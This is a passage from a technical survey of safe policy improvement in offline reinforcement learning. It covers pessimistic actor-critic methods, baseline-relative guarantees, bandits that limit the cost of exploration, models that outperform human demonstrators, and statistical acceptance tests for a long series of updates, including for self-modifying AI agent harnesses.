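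Later variants have similar guarantees. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves one for values of β that grow more slowly than √n, a narrower range than ATAC's. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the guarantee to a separate safety cost, so the new policy should match the baseline on both return and cost. Its bound on the cost includes a term that more data do not reduce.

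### Benchmark results

Robustness to β matters because an analyst with only recorded data can't try several settings and keep the best. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, re-implemented the leading methods and found that none was best on both poor and expert data. Performance varied most with the settings that control how closely a method follows the recorded behaviour.

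Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a standard collection of records from simulated robots. On one task with a one-legged hopping robot, ATAC beat the baseline for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while a version with absolute pessimism beat it only for a narrow range of β. For this comparison, they tested nine policies saved during each training run in the simulator and used the best one.

The next table shows the median score of the final policy over 10 runs. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert performance. The researchers chose β for each dataset by testing in the simulator, and took the scores for conservative Q-learning from earlier work.

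| Task and data | Baseline | ATAC | Absolute version | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 86.6 |
| Walker, training logs | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.0 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 62.4 |
| Robot hand moving a ball, expert | 101.6 | 99.4 | 74.3 | 95.0 |
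| Robot hand turning a pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 |

ATAC's final policy beat the baseline on 14 of the 16 datasets that did not involve human demonstrations, and came within about 2 points of it on the other two. On all eight datasets that involved them, it fell below the baseline even with a tuned β.

Cheng and colleagues also scored policies from throughout training, across all values of β. The median policy beat the baseline on 11 of the same 16 datasets. But on the walker's training logs, about 30% of the policies lost nearly all of the baseline's score, and on expert data for a hammering task, the median policy scored 60% below the baseline. These figures include policies from unfinished training and bad settings, but a user without a simulator might not be able to tell which policies to avoid.

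They suggest that users start at β = 0 and raise it until performance drops. This requires deploying each policy, so in a hospital every step would be a trial on patients. Such trials are less risky if the theory's assumptions hold.

### When the assumptions fail

**The function class has to contain the true values.** Step 2 of the proof depends on this assumption, which is called *realisability*. Without it, the critic's lower bound may be higher than the true gain. Cheng and colleagues allow for an approximation error ε, which adds terms proportional to √ε and βε to the permitted loss. More data do not reduce these terms, and the βε term grows if β increases with the amount of data.

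The assumption covers every policy that training might consider. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that an algorithm has to evaluate intermediate policies before it reaches a good one, and that errors accumulate if the function class can't represent those policies' values.

Competing with the best covered policy also requires *completeness*, which means that for any function f in the class, the function that predicts r + γf(s′, π) is in the class too. ATAC's improvement theorem assumes completeness, but its guarantee against falling below the baseline does not.

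Jiang and Xie cite a classic result that repeated fitting can diverge without completeness, even with unlimited data and a class that contains the true values. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The class contains functions that assign θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2, so θ = 0 gives the true values. But with equal amounts of data from both states, each round of fitting the class to the targets multiplies θ by 1.2γ. With γ = 0.95, θ grows by 14% per round and is about 700 times as large after 50 rounds.

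A larger network does not necessarily solve this problem. In the example, a class containing only the zero function is complete, but adding the other functions breaks completeness. Jiang and Xie point out that this differs from ordinary prediction problems, where a richer class can only bring the best available function closer to the truth.

Recent methods still rely on such assumptions. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) assumes realisability and a data-collecting policy that takes every action some of the time. It calls these assumptions idealised and uses experiments to show that the method works when they hold only approximately.

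The baseline has to be in the policy class, because otherwise the actor can't fall back on a policy whose lower bound on improvement is zero. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this explains ATAC's failures on human data. People's actions depend partly on what they have just done, but ATAC's policies respond only to the current state, so they may be unable to copy a person even with β = 0.

**The optimiser has to succeed.** If training stops before it finds the worst critic, L may overstate the true gain. The theorem also requires the actor's updates to do almost as well, on average, as the best fixed policy would have done against the same sequence of critics. ATAC uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that has no such guarantee for neural networks. It sets the critic's learning rate to 1,000 times the actor's so that the critic can adjust as the actor changes. The theorem applies to a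 random mixture of all the policies from training, but a user would normally deploy only one.

Jiang and Xie raise two further problems. First, practical implementations update values one decision at a time, which makes it hard for pessimism about the whole return to affect the values of later decisions. They say this breaks the guarantee for the absolute version, and ATAC uses the same kind of update. Second, the theory needs an actor that can adjust its action probabilities separately in each state. A neural network shares its weights across states, so a change that helps in one state may do harm in another. They describe training such policies efficiently, with a guarantee, as an open problem.

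### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, resembles ATAC. It trains a critic to give the actions a policy would choose low values relative to the recorded actions, while keeping the Bellman error small. Kumar and colleagues also claim that CQL safely improves on the policy that collected the data. But Cheng and colleagues note that its theory covers only highly simplified problems with countable states, and say that nobody has established what policy its updates converge to in general.

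ATAC looks for the policy with the best worst case, whereas CQL finds a pessimistic critic and derives the policy from it. In Petrik and colleagues' example, where the data don't show whether change A or change B gains 1 point, the critic that minimizes the largest possible gain assigns each change half a point. Under that critic, always choosing A looks as good as choosing between A and B by coin toss, but only the coin toss guarantees a gain.

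The benchmark doesn't show a large difference in safety between CQL and ATAC. On the 16 datasets without human demonstrations, CQL scored below the baseline on three and ATAC on two.

### A baseline that did not collect the data

ATAC's guarantee applies only to the policy that produced the records. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for any reference policy that the user wants to improve on. Its algorithm, ARMOR, seeks the largest guaranteed gain over the reference policy, as Petrik and colleagues' method does, but uses a class of learned models of the environment instead of a table of frequencies. ARMOR treats a model as plausible if its error on the data exceeds that of the best-fitting model by no more than a threshold α.

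If the plausible set contains the true environment, the new policy is no worse than the reference, with no slack, as in Petrik and colleagues' method. Raising α only adds models to the set, so a user can set it too high without losing the guarantee, although the certified gain may shrink. The lowest safe α depends on the size of the model class and on δ, but not on the amount of data. ARMOR competes with the best policy covered by the data only if α is well chosen and the data also cover the reference.

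Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle and earns 0.1 at the left end or 1 at the right end. The records contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy always moves right. An ordinary offline method learns to go left because the records contain no evidence about the right side. ARMOR learns from the same records, but some plausible models have a large reward on the right. To do no worse than the reference in those models, the new policy must also go right.

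In tests on 14 D4RL datasets, ARMOR learned a correction to the actions of a reference policy that imitated expert data and took actions the datasets did not contain. ARMOR did no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and strictly better on five. The researchers counted a result as "no worse" if the confidence intervals overlapped, which is lenient because noisy results overlap more easily. They also warn that the guarantee would fail if training doesn't come close to finding the worst model.

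ARMOR cannot keep improving its own output on the same data. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for a broad class of reference policies, including any policy that is optimal in at least one plausible model. No other policy does better in that model, so none has a positive certified gain over the reference. For example, suppose a hospital already used the reckless policy of giving everyone a rare drug after two lucky results. If the model in which the drug always works were still plausible, ARMOR could not certify any improvement on that policy.

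## How much improvement a guarantee leaves room for

Poor data coverage limits how much any method, including ARMOR, can improve on the baseline. Capping how far the new policy may move from the baseline also limits the gain, as does staying cautious while still learning.

### Errors on the two paths that matter

Petrik and colleagues prove a bound on how far their method can end up from the best possible policy. Call the optimal return minus a policy's return that policy's *loss*. If the true environment lies within the error bounds e(s, a), then

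loss of the new policy ≤ the smaller of
- the baseline's own loss, and
- 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × (ē_opt + ē_base).

Here ē_opt is the average error bound over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, and ē_base is the same average for the baseline. Errors elsewhere don't matter, so the hospital loses nothing by being completely ignorant about a treatment that neither policy would use.

Suppose the best possible rule would achieve 18 and the doctors achieve 14, a loss of 4. With γ = 0.95 and rewards measured from their midpoint, the multiplier on the errors is 380. If both average errors are 0.05, the error term is 38, which exceeds the doctors' loss, so the bound guarantees only that the new rule will lose no more than the doctors do. It guarantees a gain only if the two averages add up to less than about 0.0105. For a treatment with two equally likely results, this requires estimating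 the probability to within about 0.0026, which takes roughly 140,000 records.

The bound is tight, so in some problems the policy does lose that much. Records of the doctors' own work steadily reduce ē_base, but they reduce ē_opt only if the doctors sometimes do what the optimal rule would do.

The bound for plain optimisation has the same multiplier but uses the largest error anywhere in the model, so a single treatment that nobody has tried can make it useless. If the errors are the same everywhere, though, the error term for Petrik and colleagues' method is twice as large as plain optimisation's. Their method has the better bound when the errors are uneven or the baseline is already good.

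### A baseline that never varies

Coverage is worst when the baseline always takes the same action in the same situation. Neither SPIBB nor importance weighting can then certify any departure from the baseline. Many public rules are like this because officials want them to be predictable and easy to explain.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, address the problem by assuming a limit on how much outcomes vary between groups. Suppose a hospital treats every patient with a severity score of 10 or more and nobody below. The treatment works for 60% of patients at score 10, and the analyst assumes that this rate changes by at most one percentage point per score. It must then work for at least 59% of patients at score 9 and 58% at score 8. The method extends the treatment to a new group only if this lower limit is higher than the group's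 recorded success rate without treatment, and otherwise keeps the old rule.

In a simulated example, the old rule treated groups 10 and above, and the optimal rule was to treat everyone. The method extended treatment down to group 4, which raised the average outcome by 2.5%. Treating everyone would have raised it by 4.2%. The simulation gave the method the true limits on how fast outcomes change, which an analyst would normally have to guess.

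They then applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. The system flags people with 4 or more points as being at risk of committing a violent crime. The data came from an experiment with 1,891 cases that randomized whether the judge saw the assessment. Because the experiment didn't randomize the assessment's recommendations, the data included no flagged people with, say, 2 points.

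The analysis used an 80% confidence level and assumed that the effect of the assessment changes gradually with the score. For flagged people, the estimated effect jumped so much between 5 and 6 points that this assumption ruled out almost nothing, so the data could not show what would happen if the system flagged more people. The estimates for unflagged people varied little, so the data gave some information about what would happen if it flagged fewer.

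If a violent crime is considered between 1 and 11 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, the safe rule raises the threshold from 4 points to 6, which removes 95% of the flags. If it is considered 11 times as bad or more, the rule keeps the old threshold. The certified gain therefore depends partly on a value judgement, because the analysts choose how much benefit to assign to removing a flag, and the data only have to show that the possible harm is smaller than that benefit.

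Ben-Michael and colleagues found much less room for improvement elsewhere in the system. When they attached the cost to the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of to the flag, they could not certify any change at any confidence level above zero. The bail recommendation also stayed the same, except when a violent crime counted as no worse than recommending bail. There were hardly any cases to learn from. In two of the score groups where the data might have supported a change, the system had recommended cash bail only three times and two times, respectively.

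Stronger assumptions leave more room for improvement. If each risk factor has its own separate effect, unlimited data would be enough to determine what every flagging rule does. If pairs of factors can also interact, more than 75% of the maximum possible uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the distance between their rule and the optimal one is at most the uncertainty the assumptions leave. But the safety guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true, so an analyst who makes stronger assumptions to allow more improvement also takes a risk that δ doesn't measure.

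An organisation that can deploy policies can also collect the missing data. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes an algorithm that does this for tasks such as ranking search results. The algorithm learns a new policy from the log and deploys it once the lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance reaches the upper confidence bound for the policy in use. The new policy then takes actions that the old one rarely took, which adds data on those actions to the log. In tests on text classification and document retrieval, the algorithm learned better policies than purely offline methods.

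This doesn't work, though, if the baseline always takes the same action in a given situation. The new policy's estimate counts only the rewards from logged cases where both policies choose the same action. When rewards are between 0 and 1, that estimate can never exceed the baseline's, so the algorithm would never replace the baseline.

### Distance from the baseline

Several methods hold the new policy close to the baseline, and closeness limits the gain even when the data are unlimited. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the baseline. For a sequence of decisions, D compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. If rewards under the baseline are *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

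gain ≤ σ√(2D).

Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that this ceiling holds under the sub-Gaussian condition. Earlier work had observed the square-root pattern in experiments. In the derivation, μ is the baseline's average reward and λ is any positive number.

1. Reweight the baseline's outcomes by e^{λ(r − μ)}, so that high rewards r become more likely, and call the resulting distribution q.
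2. The KL divergence of the new policy from q works out as D − λ × gain + ln E_base[e^{λ(r − μ)}]. No KL divergence is negative, so λ × gain ≤ D + ln E_base[e^{λ(r − μ)}].
3. The sub-Gaussian condition says that the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives gain ≤ D/λ + λσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D).

*Best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest reward, is a good check. If there are no ties, its divergence from the baseline is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which for n = 100 is 4.605 − 0.99 ≈ 3.6. The table assumes normally distributed rewards.

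| Samples n | Divergence D | Ceiling on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ |

Best-of-100 achieves 93% of the improvement possible for any policy at that distance from the baseline. With normal rewards, the reweighted distribution from step 1 achieves the full improvement, raising the average reward by σ√(2D). The same limit applies to quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of a baseline's actions.

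Because of the square root, each further increase in divergence adds less to the possible gain. A divergence of 0.01 allows a gain of 0.14σ, but doubling any gain takes four times the divergence. The possible gain also depends on σ, which describes the spread of the baseline's rewards. If everything the baseline does turns out about equally well, favoring some of its behaviors over others can improve little.

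The condition on the tails is essential. If rewards follow an exponential distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, best-of-100 sampling gains about 4.2 standard deviations at the same divergence of 3.6, well above 2.7.

Moving away from the baseline does not by itself produce a gain. In the earlier example with ten treatment decisions, the baseline tossed a coin each time and a cautious candidate picked the preferred drug 60% of the time. The divergence between the two is about 0.20. Recovery is a yes-or-no outcome, so σ is at most 0.5 and the ceiling on the gain is about 32 percentage points, while the example assumed a gain of 1 point. A KL limit of this size would hardly constrain that candidate. The main difficulty was finding enough data to prove the 1-point gain.

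### The price of caution

With a fixed dataset, a cautious user forgoes some improvement, such as any gain below the minimum a test can detect. When the system can experiment, researchers can express the loss from caution as a number of rewards.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. In each round it chooses the default page or one of m alternatives and sees only the reward of the page it chose. Its total reward must always be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned, with α = 0.1 here. Its *regret* is the reward it misses by not using the best page from the start.

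Conservative UCB uses a standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), to pick the page whose reward could plausibly be highest. It then calculates a pessimistic estimate of the company's total reward if it shows that page. If the estimate meets the requirement, it shows the page. Otherwise it shows the default, which builds up a margin above the requirement so that it can try other pages later.

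Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round. Each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested page might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45 of the budget, so the algorithm shows the default nine times and tries its first alternative in round 10. With α = 0.01, it could not try one until round 100.

Over n rounds, the regret is at most of the order of

√(n·m·ℓ) + m·ℓ/(α·μ₀),

where μ₀ is the default's average reward and ℓ is a logarithmic factor. An unrestricted UCB algorithm already has the term with the square root, and the requirement to stay near the default adds the other. This extra regret grows only logarithmically with n, so the price per round shrinks towards zero. A cruder approach, which saves up a large enough budget at the start and then experiments freely, can multiply the whole regret by 1/(α·μ₀), or 20 in this example.

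Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret of the order of m/(α·μ₀) in the worst case. These formulas show how the added regret scales, but they predict its size poorly. One simulation ran for 10,000 rounds with four alternatives, one earning 0.6 and three earning 0.4. With the simpler of the paper's two confidence formulas, the upper bound on the added regret is about 23,000, while the corresponding term in the lower bound is about 1.6. Never experimenting would result in a regret of only 1,000. In the simulations, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

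Later work reduced the added regret. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gives algorithms whose added regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) handles sequences of decisions, using importance weights to check whether the next policy can be run without breaking the guarantee. Its added regret grows logarithmically with the number of episodes, provided that the policies overlap enough to keep the weights from becoming too large. The added regret is also proportional to the baseline's distance from the optimum, which fits the SPIBB experiments, where caution gave up the most improvement when the baseline was weak.

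The requirement applies only to the running total, so the company can still show a page much worse than the default if earlier pages beat the default by enough to make up for it. That may be acceptable for revenue, but a hospital can't offset harm to patients this month with last month's recoveries.

### Beating the people who made the data

These limits all allow a policy to do better than the people who produced the data. Petrik and colleagues' bound allows a policy to reach the optimum if the errors are small enough, and the KL ceiling is measured from the baseline's average. When the data come from many people, the baseline is their mixture, so a certificate compares the new policy with a typical contributor and doesn't establish whether it beats the best one.

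A policy can outperform every doctor in the data by combining the best parts of their treatments. Suppose a treatment has two stages, and a patient recovers only if both succeed. Doctor A succeeds in 90% of first stages and 50% of second stages, and doctor B has the opposite record, so each cures 45% of patients. A policy that copies A in the first stage and B in the second cures 81%, although no patient in the data had that combination. The data still cover it because they include both stages and the patients pass through the same states in between. An algorithm can find this combination if it learns the value of states, but not if it copies whole cases.

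In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the strategy game StarCraft II using about 1.4 million recorded games by players in the top 22%. The best agents first learned to imitate the players and predict who would win, then used those predictions to improve on imitation. They won 90% to 93% of games against an earlier agent that only imitated people.

Part of that margin came from better imitation. The best agent had an Elo rating of 1578, and the study's own imitation agent had 1380. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Imitation with extra training on games won by top players reached 1485. The agents didn't play the people in the dataset, so the study shows that they improved on imitation, but not that they could beat the best of those players. A version of AlphaStar that also learned by playing reached 2968.

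When Mathieu and colleagues applied the same search procedure again, this time to its own output, the agent got worse, probably because the search found unfamiliar actions with overestimated values. Several standard offline methods did worse than imitation, and offline Q-learning won no games against the built-in opponent used for testing.

Another way to surpass every contributor is to average out their errors. If three doctors each choose the right treatment 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained only to imitate can take such a vote implicitly. If it samples its moves in the same proportions as the people it learned from, its expected reward is an average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. But lowering the sampling *temperature* shifts probability towards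 the model's most likely move, and near zero the model always plays the move that got the most votes.

The test used chess models trained only on the moves and results of online games. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, above anyone in their data. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote cancels out their errors.

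The third model did not outperform the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the stronger players' moves were not varied enough, and they found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. Random mistakes would make a player rated 1500 resemble one rated 1000, but they would not make a player rated 2000 resemble one rated 1500. They also point out that their experiments are evidence only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions no human expert could devise.

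In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from and ask what data each requires. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partly wrong knowledge of them, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote.

- *Denoising* is the majority vote, and it requires independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so even a small share of votes was enough for the right one to win.
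- *Selection* means following whoever knows the subject. Here the errors may be shared, but experts have to write more often about what they know. Models reached high accuracy even when each expert knew 10% of the facts or less, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own fields.
- *Generalisation* means combining facts that no single expert knows together, such as where a person works and which country that employer is in. It requires a shared structure that the model can learn more easily than it can memorise each answer.

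*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) goes further by studying robot tasks that people can barely demonstrate. Operators used remote control to make a robot carry a plate of tomatoes, stand a marker upright and pour wine. Without help, they succeeded in 0% to 10% of attempts. The researchers then had a coding agent write *guardrails*, short programs that modify a command if it is likely to cause a failure, such as tilting the plate too far. After each round of attempts, the agent used the recordings to revise the programs.

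With the final guardrails, operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. Policies trained on the resulting data, running with the same guardrails, succeeded in 60% to 70%. The robots therefore did far better than unaided operators but no better than operators with the guardrails, who had produced much of the training data.

### What these learners needed besides a certificate

A certificate checks a candidate policy but does not create the conditions that made these candidates good. The chess and language models needed contributors who made different errors or kept to what they knew. If 60% of doctors share the same misconception and the rest are right, a policy that copies each treatment as often as doctors choose it gives the right one 40% of the time, and a policy that always follows the majority never does. If the log doesn't record outcomes, this case looks the same as one where the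 majority is right. If the log did record them, a held-out test could reject the majority rule but could not supply a better one.

Recombining fragments requires information about which ones were good. In StarCraft, the final result of every game provided it. Song and colleagues used the success or failure of each attempt to revise the guardrails, and found that policies learned more from successes and failures together than from successes alone.

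All of these studies also tested the finished system by running it. The StarCraft benchmark let researchers run agents in the game to measure and tune them, but not to collect training data. The robots made repeated physical attempts. Records alone would rarely be enough for an importance-weighted test of a policy that departs this far from its data. For example, the chess model made about 38 moves per game in the sample that Zhang and colleagues analysed. If human players would choose its preferred move 40% of the time, they would match it for a whole game about once in 10¹⁵ games, and the database held about a billion. The researchers instead rated each model by having it play 300 games against a chess engine.

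## Certifying a long series of updates

A certified update usually moves a policy only a little way from its baseline. But once the hospital adopts the new rule, its doctors start to see cases that the old rule seldom produced, and the records of those cases can support another update. The incremental version of the held-out test by Thomas and colleagues, which they call Daedalus, is a loop of this kind. It keeps a list of policies that have passed, starting with the baseline, and repeats four steps:

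1. Run the listed policy with the highest estimated return and collect a batch of trajectories.
2. Split the batch between the training set and the test set.
3. Choose and test one candidate, as in a single update.
4. If the candidate passes and has the highest estimated return so far, add it to the list and empty the test set.

Working in stages makes better use of the data. On mountain car, a single update from 200 trajectories gave an average return of about 0.6 with the t-test or BCa. A variant of Daedalus reached 0.7 to 0.86 with the same number of trajectories. Its later batches came from better policies, which gave tighter bounds for even better policies.

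### Twenty updates

Under Thomas's corrected bound, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k tests is at most kδ. For 20 tests at δ = 0.05, this limit is 1, so it guarantees nothing about the whole series. If the errors were independent, the bound would fall to about 64%, but Thomas points out that nobody has shown this lower figure applies to Daedalus, whose tests all depend on the same training data.

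The hospital can keep the total error probability to 0.05 by running each test at δ = 0.0025. The data required grow in proportion to ln(1/δ), and ln 400 is twice ln 20, so each update needs only about twice as much data as it would at δ = 0.05.

Controlling the slack takes much more data. If each new rule may fall 1 point below the one before it, and the doctors started at 14, the guaranteed return after 14 updates is 0, the worst possible. Keeping the total slack over 20 updates to 1 point limits each update to 0.05. The data required grow in proportion to 1/ζ², so each update needs 400 times as much. SPIBB's certificate for the hospital, which required about 101 million visits for each drug and state, would now require about 42 billion for each per update. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mentions that statisticians have studied this gradual decline in medical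 prediction software, where it is called "bio-creep".

The hospital could instead compare every new rule with the original doctors, as Thomas and colleagues do in their experiments. Slack then doesn't accumulate, but the twentieth update could lose everything the previous nineteen had gained and still be certified.

A strict test, which requires each candidate to beat the current policy, avoids both problems, but progress eventually stalls as the gains become too small to detect reliably. Suppose the first update raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points and each later update adds half as much as the one before. Even if the hospital can try candidates directly on patients, it needs about 600 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the first gain, 2,500 for the second, 9,900 for the third and 40,000 for the fourth. With 10,000 patients per round, the fourth update would pass about 35%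 of the time and the sixth about 9%, compared with 5% for a candidate with no gain.

### Steps small enough to guarantee a gain

Conservative policy iteration, the algorithm by Kakade and Langford, makes each step so small that it must be an improvement. It looks for a policy π′ that has a positive average advantage, A, in the states that the current policy visits. It then follows π′ in a share α of decisions and the current policy in the rest. The gain is at least

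α/(1 − γ) × [ A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ],

where ε is the largest average advantage or disadvantage of π′ in any single state. The term with A is the gain if patients kept reaching the same states as before. The subtracted term allows for new states. It is small when α is small, because after t decisions the chance that a patient has received any decision from π′ is only 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ.

With γ = 0.95, A = 0.1 and ε = 1, the formula guarantees a gain only if α is below about 0.28%. The guaranteed gain is largest, at 0.0014, when α is about 0.14%. Adopting π′ completely would gain 2 points if patients still reached the same states, but the formula doesn't rule out that they would reach much worse ones.

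*Trust-region* methods also limit the size of each update, usually by capping the divergence between the old policy and the new one. The best known is trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that the theoretically sound version of TRPO is too hard to compute, so practical versions relax it. These versions therefore lack the guarantee of steady improvement that motivated TRPO.

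In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend this approach to agents that learn a model of their environment from images. They limit the ratio between an action's new and old probability to the range from 2 − C to C. With C = 1.02, an action that the old policy takes half the time must keep a probability between 49% and 51%. They prove that if the agent always chooses the policy with the highest average advantage within this range, its performance never falls and converges to the optimum. This theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact advantages, and a starting policy that takes every action some of the time.

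Another of their theorems covers updates that rely on the learned model. The true gain is at least the predicted gain minus

ζ = T × (L_R/γ + K·L_P) × [ 1/(1/ρ − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ].

Here T is the average episode length, K reflects how sharply values can change between similar states, and ρ is the largest probability ratio, which must be below 1/γ. L_R and L_P are the model's errors in predicting rewards and next states. They are averaged over the current policy's data, so the theorem doesn't require records of every action in every state.

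The slack can still be large. If γ = 0.95, ρ = 1.02 and episodes last 100 steps, an average reward error of 0.001 gives a slack of about 5.6 out of a possible 20, even when the model predicts every next state perfectly. Each update also has its own slack, so the total accumulates over a series of updates.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, doesn't enforce the limit strictly. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that removes the incentive to move an action's probability outside a chosen range. DeepSPI also subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantage, which discourages updates where the model is inaccurate.

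A small maze shows what can go wrong without this. Two branches end in similar-looking squares, but moving up earns a bonus in one and a large penalty in the other. The current policy never moves up, so it doesn't need to distinguish the squares. PPO learned to treat them as one state and got a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them separate and got about 8.

Delgrange and colleagues also tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games, with random variation in the starting position and the controls. Its aggregate scores were better than those of PPO and of a version of PPO with a similar model but no limit on how that model changes the policy. DeepSPI also predicted transitions more accurately. A variant that trained its policy only on imagined games scored below both comparison methods. These scores and prediction errors don't establish how often an update made the agent worse. The theorem is also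 stricter than common practice. At γ = 0.99, the value usually used to train Atari agents, it requires ratios below 1.0101, while PPO's usual range extends to at least 1.1.

### Collecting data that the next update can use

Small policy updates produce data much like the data the agent already has. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that this biases the tests in favor of candidates that resemble the deployed policy, because importance-weighted estimates vary least for them. The search can therefore get stuck in one region.

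One proposed method deploys several policies that have passed the test and divides the trajectories equally among them. This keeps the average variance of the estimates the same but spreads it more evenly across candidates. In a 4 × 4 gridworld with 40 trajectories per round, the method confirmed an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, compared with 22 when deploying a single policy. It succeeded in all 50 runs, while the single-policy version failed in five.

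Wrong acceptances stayed well below 5%. However, Cohen and colleagues' procedure for testing several candidates limits the expected share of bad policies among those accepted, which is weaker than limiting the chance of accepting any bad policy. Other methods, such as that of Daoudi and colleagues, allow some bad exploratory policies as long as the running total stays close to the baseline's.

Exploration also sets a minimum on the number of updates. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with H decisions in which d numerical features describe each state and action, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Each deployment can collect a large but limited number of trajectories, N. They prove that in the worst case, finding a near-optimal policy takes a number of deployments of the order of

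- dH, if each deployed policy is deterministic;
- H/log_d(NH), if policies can randomise.

Many deployments are needed because an agent can't study late decisions until it knows how to reach them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment with several stages, where patients drop out if an early stage doesn't work and the hospital learns little about the later ones. Each deployment lets the agent learn about only log_d(NH) or so further decisions. With d = 10, H = 100 and N = 1,000,000 trajectories per deployment, the formulas give about 1,000 deterministic deployments or 12 randomised ones, ignoring constants. Collecting ten times as many trajectories per deployment would reduce the number of randomised deployments only from 12 to 11.

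These bounds don't require the intermediate policies to be safe, and adding that requirement can't reduce the number. For 1,000 updates, keeping the total failure probability at 0.05 takes about 3.3 times as much data per update as a single test, while keeping the total slack fixed takes a million times as much.

### Reused test data and a changing world

Emptying the test set after every success wastes data, so Thomas and colleagues ran their experiments with Daedalus2, a variant that keeps the test data. But the old test data then influence the candidates they are used to test, because each test result determines which policy runs next, and that policy's data help to select the next candidate. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small compared with the benefit of a larger test set.

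Wu, Yin and colleagues prove that an evaluator can safely reuse a fixed pool of test items, provided that the evaluator finalizes the candidate before drawing a new random sample from the pool with replacement. The certificate remains valid even if earlier tests used some of the same items. But it covers only performance on that pool, so it doesn't show that the candidate is better on new cases.

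The assumption of an unchanging environment is also harder to defend over a long series of updates. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because the environment changes. In 2020, Chandak and colleagues proposed a test for environments that change smoothly. It estimates how well a candidate policy would have done at different times in the past, and uses the trend to forecast the policy's future performance. The forecast can be badly wrong if the environment changes suddenly.

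Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the total change in the mix of tasks from the certified gain in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mix shifts by 1% between updates, each shift can lower the average reward by up to 0.01. Over 20 updates, this could cancel a certified gain of 0.2.

### Acceptance tests for self-modifying AI

Cai and colleagues study AI agents that rewrite their own *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would change its own code only after proving that the change was useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for learning systems, so Wu, Yin and colleagues replace them with statistical tests. Their Statistical Gödel Machine accepts a change only if fresh data show that it improves a fixed measure of performance.

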